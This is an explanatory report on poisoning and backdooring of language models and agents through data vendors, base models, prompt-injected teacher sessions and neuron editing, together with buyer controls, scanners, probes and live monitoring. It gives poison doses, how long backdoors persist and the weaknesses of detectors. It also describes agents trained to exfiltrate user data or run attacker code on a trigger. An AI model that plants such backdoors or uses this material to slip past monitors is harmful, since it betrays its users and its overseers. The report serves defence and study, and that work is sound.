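Developers of agents also need training environments, which are simulated computers, websites or pieces of software where an agent practises tasks, usually with a program that scores the result. Whoever writes the scoring program influences what the agent learns to do. Base models mostly come from public sites, where a team can download either the original developer's file or a version that a stranger has fine-tuned and re-uploaded.

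Labelling vendors often don't do the work themselves. Scale AI, one of the largest, used independent contractors who worked through two platforms it owned, Remotasks and Outlier. Scale AI dealt with accounts on those platforms, and the person behind an account might have passed the task to a chatbot. If the hospital's vendor works the same way, some of the "doctors' answers" it supplies may come from a model that the hospital never chose. That model can pass on its traits to a model trained on its answers, even if the text looks harmless.

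A large company can use its own staff instead of vendors, but the staff may object. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reported that Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data and that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt. In-house work makes it easier to know who wrote what, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee from poisoning the data.

### Unqualified contributors at Scale AI

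In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with spam for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents define spam as gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by a GPT model.

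Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were paid anyway, because reviewers could not catch them all. A former manager who oversaw reviews said nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees customers required. The manager also said the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some contributors used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to return after supervisors removed them. Internal memos called for excluding all contributors from some countries, including Egypt and Kenya, and advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting chatbot text.

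Customers had reason to expect better, because Scale AI had positioned itself as a premium alternative to low-paid labelling, according to *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical commentary on casilli.fr. Scale AI called the Inc. story inaccurate and said it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers.

### Would malicious work have passed too?

The documents make it plausible that a saboteur could have joined the programme, but they don't establish that one could have poisoned Google's models. If nobody verified degrees, a false biography would have been enough to get in, and if banned contributors could return, being caught once would not have kept a saboteur out.

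They are much weaker evidence about what reached Google. The spam in the programme may not all have ended up in the delivered data, and Google may have run its own checks on top of Scale AI's. The memos also show that the spam was noticed.

Even if Scale AI's defence is entirely true, it concerns the quality of the answers and doesn't establish that contributors are honest. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a careful saboteur would write good answers nearly all the time, so a filter that removed all the gibberish could still miss the planted answers. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a simple backdoor. A contributor who completed ten tasks a day could write 90 in nine days.

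The task would determine what the saboteur could plant. A contributor who only answers set questions can insert a false claim, while one who also writes the questions can put a trigger in them too. Landymore does not describe the Bulba tasks in enough detail to say which kind they were. People who worked there said basic checks on contributors were missing, but the incident does not show that anyone poisoned a model or that an attempt would have succeeded.

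Business Insider found that Scale AI managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project material, and some of the files were editable. An outsider who changed a labelling manual could have caused every contributor who followed it carefully to produce wrong labels. Duplicate checks would not have revealed the errors, because the contributors would have agreed with one another. TechRepublic does not report that anyone changed a manual.

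### The Mercor breach

Mercor's security breach in March 2026 began with software the company had not written. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then published the two malicious versions of LiteLLM described earlier, which stole passwords, keys and database credentials. Both versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

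Lapsus$, an extortion group, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The stolen material may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

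Stealing training data may reveal how a developer trains its models but doesn't make the models worse, whereas altering the data could poison them. Nolan, The Next Web and the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* all describe exposed or stolen data, but none reports that anyone changed a training example. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets "may have been compromised", which could mean either theft or alteration.

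The intruders' motives also make alteration less likely, because an extortionist needs the victim to know about the break-in, while poisoning works best if nobody suspects one. But motive is weak evidence, and a stolen database credential may let its holder change data as well as read it. Mercor's customers could check for changes by comparing their datasets with hashes recorded before the breach. This would not work for examples that contractors were still writing when the breach happened, since there would be no finished earlier version to compare.

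The theft could also help someone poison data later. Mercor held information about how its customers select and label examples, which could help an attacker write examples that pass their checks. The stolen interviews and identity documents might let an impostor apply for work as a real doctor with valid qualifications. A customer that receives a breach notice should ask about future deliveries as well as past ones.

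Mercor lost less business after its breach than one might expect. In July 2026, Dina wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the company had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its remaining customers. Mercor was telling investors it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October.

### What a dishonest supplier can achieve

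No one has reported that the supplier in either incident meant to cause harm. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the case of a malicious supplier in the laboratory, using agents fine-tuned for two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The planted behaviour was to send confidential information about the user or the user's task to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared. Task success is the share of assigned tasks that the agent completed.

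The researchers first acted as a data supplier who slips poisoned examples into an otherwise good dataset. With 4,000 clean examples of shop tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. With about 45,000 clean examples from WebArena, 225 poisoned examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%.

Researchers have also tested an attack that requires no access to the dataset. Developers often collect examples by letting a strong teacher model work through websites or tools while a program records its actions. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can add instructions that the teacher reads and obeys, which is known as prompt injection. The program then records the harmful action as part of a good example, and the smaller model trained on these examples learns from it.

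| Source of the poison | Benchmark and model size | Poisoned examples | Attack success | Task success before fine-tuning | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | τ-Bench, 3 billion | 200 | 47% | 9.0% | 33.0% |
| Data supplier | τ-Bench, 7 billion | 200 | 99.7% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Data supplier | WebArena, 7 billion | about 11,000 | 100% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| Manipulated tool | τ-Bench, 7 billion | 200 | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
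| Manipulated web pages | WebArena, 8 billion | 1,242 | 92% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

In every row, the poisoned data made the agent much better at its job, which is what a buyer would look for. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that task performance does not reveal the backdoor. That is right for a buyer who has no clean model to compare with, though the poison may have lowered performance somewhat. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% on τ-Bench after clean fine-tuning, about six points higher than the version trained with 200 poisoned examples. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the hospital would not have a clean version of its model anyway.

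In the tests with manipulated tools and pages, the trigger was the injected text itself. Even before fine-tuning, the smaller models obeyed it in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Poisoning raised these figures to 100% and 92%. The attack therefore greatly strengthened a weakness the models already had, rather than creating a secret behaviour.

Vendor controls are hard to apply to this route, because the hospital could have an excellent contract with the company that runs its teacher model and still receive poisoned examples through a website owner neither of them has heard of. On WebArena, other AI models labelled and scored each recorded session before it could enter the dataset, but the 1,242 poisoned examples still got in. Most of the dedicated safeguards that Boisvert and colleagues tested against their attacks also failed, although a few worked well on the web benchmark.

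### A backdoored base model after clean fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues then simulated an attack by a model supplier. They fine-tuned agents that had a strong backdoor on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after as many as 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, it stayed at 100%.

The τ-Bench test was not very demanding for the backdoor. The researchers planted it at a poison rate of 50%, far more than it needed, and ran full clean fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate used for planting. They tested the agents on airline tasks, but only 70 of the clean examples in each run concerned such tasks. The rest were general examples of tool use.

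The WebArena experiment addresses part of this criticism. Its clean examples came from the same collection as the poisoned ones, with the poison removed, and its learning rates were in the same range as before. A customer is unlikely to have clean data that matches the poisoned data so closely. But the starting poison rate was again high, at 25%, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor planted with only 100 or 200 examples would last as well.

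All of this training was supervised, meaning the models imitated recorded examples. Commercial agents usually go through reinforcement learning too. Later work supports Boisvert and colleagues' prediction that this would not remove a backdoor, because a backdoored agent still completes its tasks and so earns its reward.

### Microsoft's work on coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned on Microsoft's security blog (*Trained to betray*) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code on its user's computer. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measures this kind of attack. For that paper, the team acted as an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, plants a backdoor, and publishes the result as an improved coding agent.

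They used models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on an ordinary user's own hardware. The clean training set had about 2,400 solved coding tasks. To this they added poisoned examples, and for each of those a clean counterpart without the trigger. If ρ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of original clean ones, the poisoned share of the final mixture is

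ρ ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

With 1,200 poisoned examples, ρ is 0.5 and the share is a quarter. With 600, it is a sixth.

On tasks like those in training, both doses worked at least 86% of the time. On five public code repositories that the models had not seen in training, 600 poisoned examples gave average success rates of 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the planted action. With 1,200 examples, the range rose to 84% to 95%. With 240 or fewer, the backdoor never worked on these repositories.

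Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 examples, but they tested their shop agents on shop tasks. When they moved agents trained on poisoned shop data to airline tasks, the attack's success rate on the smaller agent fell from 47% to 1% with 200 poisoned examples. On the larger agent, it fell only from 99.7% to 82%. So a modest amount of poison may stop working when the buyer uses the model for something new, but a buyer can't rely on that. The two teams also used different models and training methods, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

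A single contributor would struggle to supply a sixth or a quarter of a training set, so the Kerkoporta attack suits a dishonest model supplier better than a dishonest contributor. The poisoned examples were also easy to recognise when read, but someone who downloads the finished model never sees them.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues used a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair this. The smaller model's average score on a test of command-line work fell from 31.0% to 24.1% with the backdoor, then rose to 35.6% after retraining. On a test of real software repairs, it fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, then recovered to 40.9%. During this retraining, the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's average scores barely recovered, mostly because it often ran out of time, but its backdoor also survived.

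The backdoored model can beat the clean one, but the comparison slightly favors it because the clean model had no extra reinforcement learning. A user choosing between two downloads would not know or care about that. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reaches the more worrying conclusion stated in its title, and the attacker it considers needs no access to the reinforcement learning stage.

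A dishonest model supplier may not need training data to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone can backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft also found that leading AI agents can detect such edits. A model from an honest original developer can still be poisoned, because Hu and colleagues showed that text planted in pretraining data can also backdoor an agent.

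### What each control would have caught

Seven controls available to buyers cover most of these cases. The assessments in the table are untested judgements about what would probably have happened with better contracts.

| Control | What it would probably have caught | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and qualification checks | Scale AI contributors without the required degrees, and many who returned after a ban | A fee for each person, and a store of sensitive documents |
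| Seeded test items | Gibberish and careless answers | Expert time to write new items as old ones become known |
| Duplicate labelling | Careless answers and some planted ones | Paying twice for part of the work |
| A limit on each contributor's items | A backdoor planted by one dishonest writer | Recruiting and checking more people |
| Audit rights | Missing background checks and overloaded reviewers at Scale AI | Auditors' fees and the vendor's time |
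| Incident notice | Nothing directly, but Mercor's customers would know which deliveries to recheck | Little money, but legal risk for the vendor |
| Exit terms | Nothing directly, but they let a customer stop taking deliveries | Keeping a second supplier available |

An example with invented prices shows how the controls work together. Suppose the hospital orders 10,000 question-and-answer pairs at $10 each, or $100,000 in total, and 100 writers produce 100 pairs each. One of the writers is dishonest.

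**Seeded test items** are questions whose answers the buyer already knows, mixed in with ordinary work. A spammer who gets half of all questions wrong has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of passing ten of them. A dishonest writer will probably pass all ten by answering every seeded question properly and planting poison only in pairs they write themselves. Seeded items are therefore a cheap and effective way to check quality, but they are poor at detecting dishonesty.

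**Duplicate labelling** means giving the same item to two people who can't see each other's work. Having a second writer answer 1,000 of the 10,000 questions would cost the hospital another $10,000. If the dishonest writer poisoned all 100 of their pairs, about ten will be among the duplicates, and there is less than a 0.01% chance that none will. A second writer who doesn't know about the trigger will answer the question normally, so the two answers will differ.

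The hospital still has to notice the difference. If honest doctors disagree on a tenth of questions, the ten planted answers will be mixed in with about 100 ordinary disagreements, and a busy reviewer may take them for mistakes. They stand out if each pair is labeled with a code for its writer, because all ten will have the same code. The code can be a random number, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Adding the codes costs almost nothing and makes most of the other controls work better.

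**A limit on each contributor** should be a fixed number of pairs, not a percentage of the order, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A 1% limit would allow a writer only 10 pairs in an order of 1,000 but a dangerous 1,000 pairs in an order of 100,000. With a limit of 20 pairs, a dishonest writer would need five accounts to plant 100. The vendor of a 10,000-pair order would also need at least 500 writers instead of 100, which would raise the cost of identity checks from $3,000 to $15,000 at $30 each.

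The limit depends on those identity checks, because a writer who can open five accounts can get around it. The checks also create a privacy risk, since a vendor can lose the documents it collects, as Mercor did with its contractors' documents. A vendor can reduce that risk by deleting the documents, where the law allows it, and keeping a record that each person passed.

These controls assume an honest vendor with a few dishonest workers. A dishonest vendor can invent the writers' codes, report that everyone passed, and tell its staff which items are tests. To guard against this, the hospital would have to write the test items itself, buy the duplicate answers from another company, and have its own pharmacist review the answers that disagree.

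### Contract terms

Audit rights let a buyer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect a vendor's records and working methods. They are mainly useful for checking what the delivered data doesn't show, such as whether anyone verifies workers' degrees. At Mercor, an auditor might have asked how quickly new versions of outside software reached the company's systems. If the two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes, as The Next Web reported, a company that waited a day before installing any update would have missed both. The contract should extend audit rights to subcontractors, because otherwise a vendor can pass an audit while unaudited subcontractors do the work.

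An incident notice clause obliges the vendor to report a break-in within a fixed time. Mercor said that it would communicate with customers "directly as appropriate", which lets Mercor decide when to tell them and how much. Most breach notices concentrate on whose personal information was stolen, because that is what privacy laws cover. For a customer worried about poisoning, a better clause would also require the vendor to say whether the intruder could change data as well as read it, which datasets the intruder could reach, and on what dates.

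The hospital would want exit terms that let it stop without a penalty, keep the delivered pairs and the writers' codes, and get the vendor's help with any investigation that starts later. Those records matter more than a refund, because leaving does not repair a model that has already learned from bad data. The terms should also let the customer leave if the vendor's ownership changes. Google and Scale AI parted after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, as Landymore notes.

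### Why small buyers struggle

A small buyer has little bargaining power. Meta is a large enough customer to put pressure on Mercor by pausing their work together, but when it did, Mercor's valuation still rose. A vendor with customers of that size has little reason to change its standard contract for a hospital's $100,000 order.

The other difficulty is that audits have fixed costs. A $20,000 audit would add 0.2% to a $10 million order but 20% to the hospital's. Ten hospitals that bought together could share one audit for $2,000 each and would have more bargaining power. A vendor could also commission a single independent audit and show the report to every customer. The report is useful if it covers recruitment and review as well as computer security.

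Unlike a large developer, the hospital can read everything it buys. A pharmacist spending two minutes on each pair would need about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work, to check 10,000 pairs. That is expensive, but it would probably catch most false doses and needs no cooperation from the vendor. It would be less reliable against a backdoor whose poisoned examples look harmless one at a time.

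These terms don't help with the base model, which the hospital downloads for free and whose developer it has no contract with beyond a licence. Licences for free models usually disclaim responsibility for defects, and there is no fee to withhold. The hospital can download the file from the original developer rather than use a stranger's modified version, and it can favour developers that publish an AI bill of materials. If it wants the right to audit the developer or be told about incidents, it will probably have to pay for a supported model from a company that agrees to those terms.

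## Monitoring: what screening, testing and live observation can detect

Poison that gets past a buyer's checks does lasting harm only if nobody notices it, which is the fifth condition for a successful attack. "Monitoring" can mean any of four activities, which examine different things and so reveal different signs of poisoning. For example, a developer might filter its training text, while a hospital might log its assistant's answers.

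| Activity | What it examines | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening data before training | Documents and labels | Gibberish, odd strings, answers that conflict with a reference work | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Examining weights | The model's numbers, or its internal activity on test inputs | Traces of a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows | Kinds of backdoor the scanner was not built for |
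| Testing behaviour before release | Answers to prompts the tester chooses | Harm on subjects the tester asks about | Behaviour behind a trigger the tester never types |
| Watching inputs and outputs in use | Real questions, answers and actions | A backdoor at the moment somebody uses it | Dormant backdoors, and harm that looks like an ordinary mistake |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, place similar defences throughout a model's life, from scanning the data for poisoning to detecting anomalies after release. They also list benchmarks and monitoring logs as things an attacker can poison, so these need protection too.

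### Screening 260 million documents

Suppose a developer has collected 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about as much text as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. The developer has a screen that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones:

Poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.9 = 225

Clean documents flagged: 259,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 260,000

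Fewer than one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. Reading every flagged document at a minute each would take one person about two years. Discarding them unread removes 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that did not produce a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

However, a developer who discards all the flagged documents without reading any won't learn of the attack. Reading a random 5,000 of them would take about two weeks, and the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 225 poisoned documents, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

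All of this depends on the assumed catch rate. A screen might well catch 90% of documents in which gibberish follows a strange string, but poison that reads like ordinary text contains far fewer signs that a screen could detect.

| Catch rate | Poisoned documents left out of 250 | Documents an attacker must get in for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 10% | 225 | about 280 |
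| 0.1% | 250 | 250 |

In the bottom row, the screen flags poison no more often than clean text, so it gives no protection. The public quality filters described earlier do little better. The agent backdoor that best survived post-training came from poison written as ordinary prose, the hardest kind to screen for.

The hospital group, which bought 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, is in a better position. If 90 are poisoned, the same screen flags 81 of them and about 10 clean ones, and a pharmacist can read all 91 in three hours. If the screen caught only 10% of the poisoned pairs, it would still flag nine of them, along with about 10 clean ones. The other 81 would remain in the data, but a pharmacist who confirms that a few of one writer's answers were planted can remove everything that writer produced.

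### What a million test prompts can find

Behavioural testing means prompting a finished model and checking its answers. It can reveal a false claim about a drug far more easily than a backdoor.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every billion ordinary prompts. The chance that a million test prompts include it is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

An even chance of the trigger appearing would take nearly 700 million prompts. The backdoor would also have to work that time, and somebody would have to notice that the answer was wrong. The attacker has none of these problems, because they know the trigger and can put it in a prompt at will.

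A prompt often doesn't have to match the trigger as exactly as this calculation assumes, which helps the tester. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random fragments of their triggers. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of it. If counting partial matches made working triggers a thousand times more common, a million prompts would have a 63% chance of including at least one. But a tester can't know in advance whether a model responds to that many partial matches.

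### Why unchanged benchmark scores are weak evidence

If a share q of a benchmark's questions contains the trigger, a backdoored model's score is

score = (1 − q) × normal score + q × triggered score

For a rare trigger, q is practically zero, so the score is normal. A benchmark would expose a backdoor only if planting it had damaged the model's general ability, but the backdoored agents described earlier often scored as well as or better than clean ones.

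A pass can leave the chance that a model is backdoored almost unchanged. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a buyer puts that chance at 10%, and that 95% of clean models and 90% of backdoored ones reach the expected score. After a pass, the chance is still 9.5%. A fail would deserve investigation, but 5% of clean models would fail too.

### What the TrojAI programme tested

Because testing is so unlikely to hit a trigger, researchers have tried to find backdoors in the model itself. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to do this, and Reese and colleagues reported the results in early 2026. The programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and can't inspect its training data. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, from small malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them.

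For each round of the contest, research teams received sample models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and wrote programs to tell them apart. NIST then tested the programs on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet. Teams received a thousand or more sample models in early rounds, but 12 and 11 in the two detection rounds on large language models.

The main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the first language-model round, in April 2024, four teams' best programs each scored 1.0 on 12 hidden models. Those scores are too high to be luck, but 12 models are too few to establish an error rate.

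The evaluators later ran the same four programs on models with weaker backdoors, in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Such backdoors still matter if an attacker can try many times. The programs' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, scores had fallen less, by a median of under 0.05, even though the backdoors were far weaker than the originals.

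### How far TrojAI's results carry over

The contest made large language models easier to judge than they would be in practice. The evaluators could not afford to train them from scratch, so they fine-tuned public ones, and a detector could compare a suspect model with its clean original. The hospital could do the same with a stranger's modified copy, but not with a base model whose only version may be poisoned. In the April 2024 round, the triggers were also fixed phrases, and a model that had learned one would often complete it when given the first word.

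The two main approaches performed differently as models grew. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models and degrades badly on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably more successful, especially in later rounds, but it needs much more computing power, and there are too many possible text inputs to search them all.

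False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and detectors flagged some of these as planted behaviour. Detectors also tended to overfit to one round and lose accuracy when training settings changed. Reese and colleagues call the security of today's largest models "an unsolved security challenge", and their programme tested only models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

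### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. It needs no labelled sample models or clean original, and it works in four steps.

1. It draws out memorised text. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples strongly, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's question, then records what the model writes under 510 different settings.
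2. It collects strings that recur in this output, which leaves far fewer candidates than the whole vocabulary.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, L = γA + δE + ζD. A measures how strongly the model connects the question to the candidate, E how varied its output is, and D how likely its normal answer remains. The other three symbols are fixed weights. A real trigger tends to lower all three measures, because the model largely ignores the question and produces a narrow range of abnormal answers.
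4. It tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

In tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The sample of clean models is small, however. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

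The team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, so the tests don't cover a backdoor that entered through web text during pretraining. The last step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. The team measured insecure code with a program that counts vulnerabilities, and the hospital would need something that recognises a wrong dose.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, can't examine models available only as an online service, and should be one component of a wider defence. Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific string may be especially hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series. When the model then wrote freely 512 times, only one text had anything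 to do with the backdoor. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

### Reading a backdoor from the weights

Other scanners compare a fine-tuned model with its original. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to turn the difference between the two sets of weights into a one-page list of the words fine-tuning had affected most. A language model then read this list with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The planted backdoor made generated code contact a different internet address.

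The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the statement said that the change of address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47, so it was comparing the change with the buyer's order. This kind of check would suit the hospital, because the hospital knows what it ordered.

Bulut had designed the page around this kind of backdoor, and the reviewer did worse on other kinds. It flagged 6 of 15 models that made an extra request, none of 12 that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 with harmful behaviours that another AI model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that change a model without replacing its weights. Comparing the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks worked better, catching 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

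*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger instead. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token, compared with several clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the comparison models, but correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

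| Scanner | Tested on | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed-sentence backdoors, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut, weights only | Changed internet address, 270 million parameters | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut, comparing outputs | The same backdoor | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) | Edited neurons in three base models | 91% | 10% |
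| *TokenScanner* (2026) | Adapters for image generators | 97% | 11% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because each scanner was tested on different backdoors. *Lazare, veni foras* covers the neuron-editing technique described earlier. Its detector was trained on edited versions of the same three base models it was tested on, which probably inflates the result. The paper also reports a test in which AI agents audited 114 edited models directly, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 called 47 of them clean.

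A scanner can also catch backdoors by flagging almost every model. In a first trial on eight models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly identified all three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious". Such results would do little to help a buyer decide which model to approve.

Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs by Goldwasser and co-workers that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. The proofs cover certain simple networks and assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, whereas someone who plants web pages has to rely on ordinary training. Kaneko, also cited by Khilar, argues that an inspector can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from poisoned examples. If that is right, a dishonest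 model supplier has an advantage over inspectors that a dishonest data supplier lacks.

### Watching a model in use

Monitoring a model while people use it has a great advantage over testing it, because the attacker supplies the trigger. The monitor can examine the input, the model's internal activity, or the output.

Some monitors try to reject inputs that contain a trigger. In TrojAI's image tests, one such filter, trained on 288 labelled models, cut the attack success rate to 20%. With the filter, accuracy on ordinary images was 84% for backdoored models and 91% for clean ones, partly because it rejected some harmless images. *LoRAScan* (2026) applies the idea to language models with adapters, and its tests on 75 backdoored adapters measure both the share of triggered prompts rejected and the share of harmless prompts let through. A hospital needs both figures, because a filter that wrongly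 rejects 1% of the 10,000 questions staff ask each day leaves 100 unanswered, and staff will soon want it switched off.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 AUC on deliberately backdoored models, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. Both can be right, because the attacker's own prompt activates the backdoor once the model is in use. Before release, defenders don't know the trigger, so the probe has nothing to detect. It remains uncertain whether probes would do as well on backdoors that researchers did not build themselves.

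Checks on outputs can block harm without detecting the backdoor that caused it. The hospital could compare every dose in an answer with its own drug reference and hold back any that exceeds the maximum. An agent's operator could allow connections only to servers on an approved list. Such rules stop only the harms someone anticipated, but they work whether the cause is poisoning, prompt injection or an ordinary error. They are also easier to trust than specialised detectors, most of which failed against the poisoned agents in *Malice in Agentland*.

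### Would anyone have found the poisoned models?

People often argue that the risk from poisoned models must be small because few have turned up in use. They assume, without saying so, that someone would have found more if more existed.

The absence of known cases is good evidence that few poisoned models are in use only if such models are likely to be found. Suppose n poisoned models are in use and each has an independent probability d of being found. The chance that nobody has found any is (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 50%, the chance that five models would all go undiscovered is about 3%. If d is 1%, about 300 could be in use and there would still be a 5% chance that nobody had found one. If d is 0.1%, the number rises to about 3,000.

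Monitoring is fairly likely to detect malicious code in model files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face in a controlled environment and flagged 23, and inspection confirmed that all 23 contained harmful code. However, the scan did not check for poisoned weights.

Routine checks can also miss poisoned models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), those scanners check for malware, unsafe file formats and vulnerable software, and a poisoned test model passed them without a warning.

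Scanning the weights of every model on a site would be possible but laborious. At Bulut's false-alarm rate of 2.2%, a scan of 77,974 clean models would flag about 1,700, and somebody would have to investigate each one. The existing scanner studies can't substitute for a site-wide scan, because they have to treat some models as clean. *Lazare, veni foras* counts its 103 public models as clean because the researchers had not edited them. If one of them had carried a backdoor planted by someone else and the detector had caught it, the study would have recorded a false alarm.

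Victims may not recognise an attack. Language models often make mistakes without being poisoned, so a doctor who sees one wrong dose will probably blame an ordinary error. Outsiders can't scan the weights of the leading commercial models. The assumption that poisoned weights will be detected is therefore mostly false.

### The documented cases

The public record is thin, and most of the cases in it turn out to be something other than a poisoned language model.

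| Case | What the evidence supports | Strength as evidence of model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Users taught it abusive language within a day | Strong, but it was openly learning from the public |
| Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal | People submitted misleading material to systems that learned from it | Good for the attempts, but neither is a language model |
| Sabotage at ByteDance | An intern allegedly interfered with model training | Weak |
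| Activists' pages in Common Crawl, 2026 | Corrupted text reached a source of training data | Strong for entry, none for an effect on a model |
| False report of Donald Trump's death on DuckDuckGo, 2026 | An AI summary repeated a planted hoax | Weak, since live search is the likelier cause |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face | Uploaded models contained harmful code | None, because the attack was on the computer |
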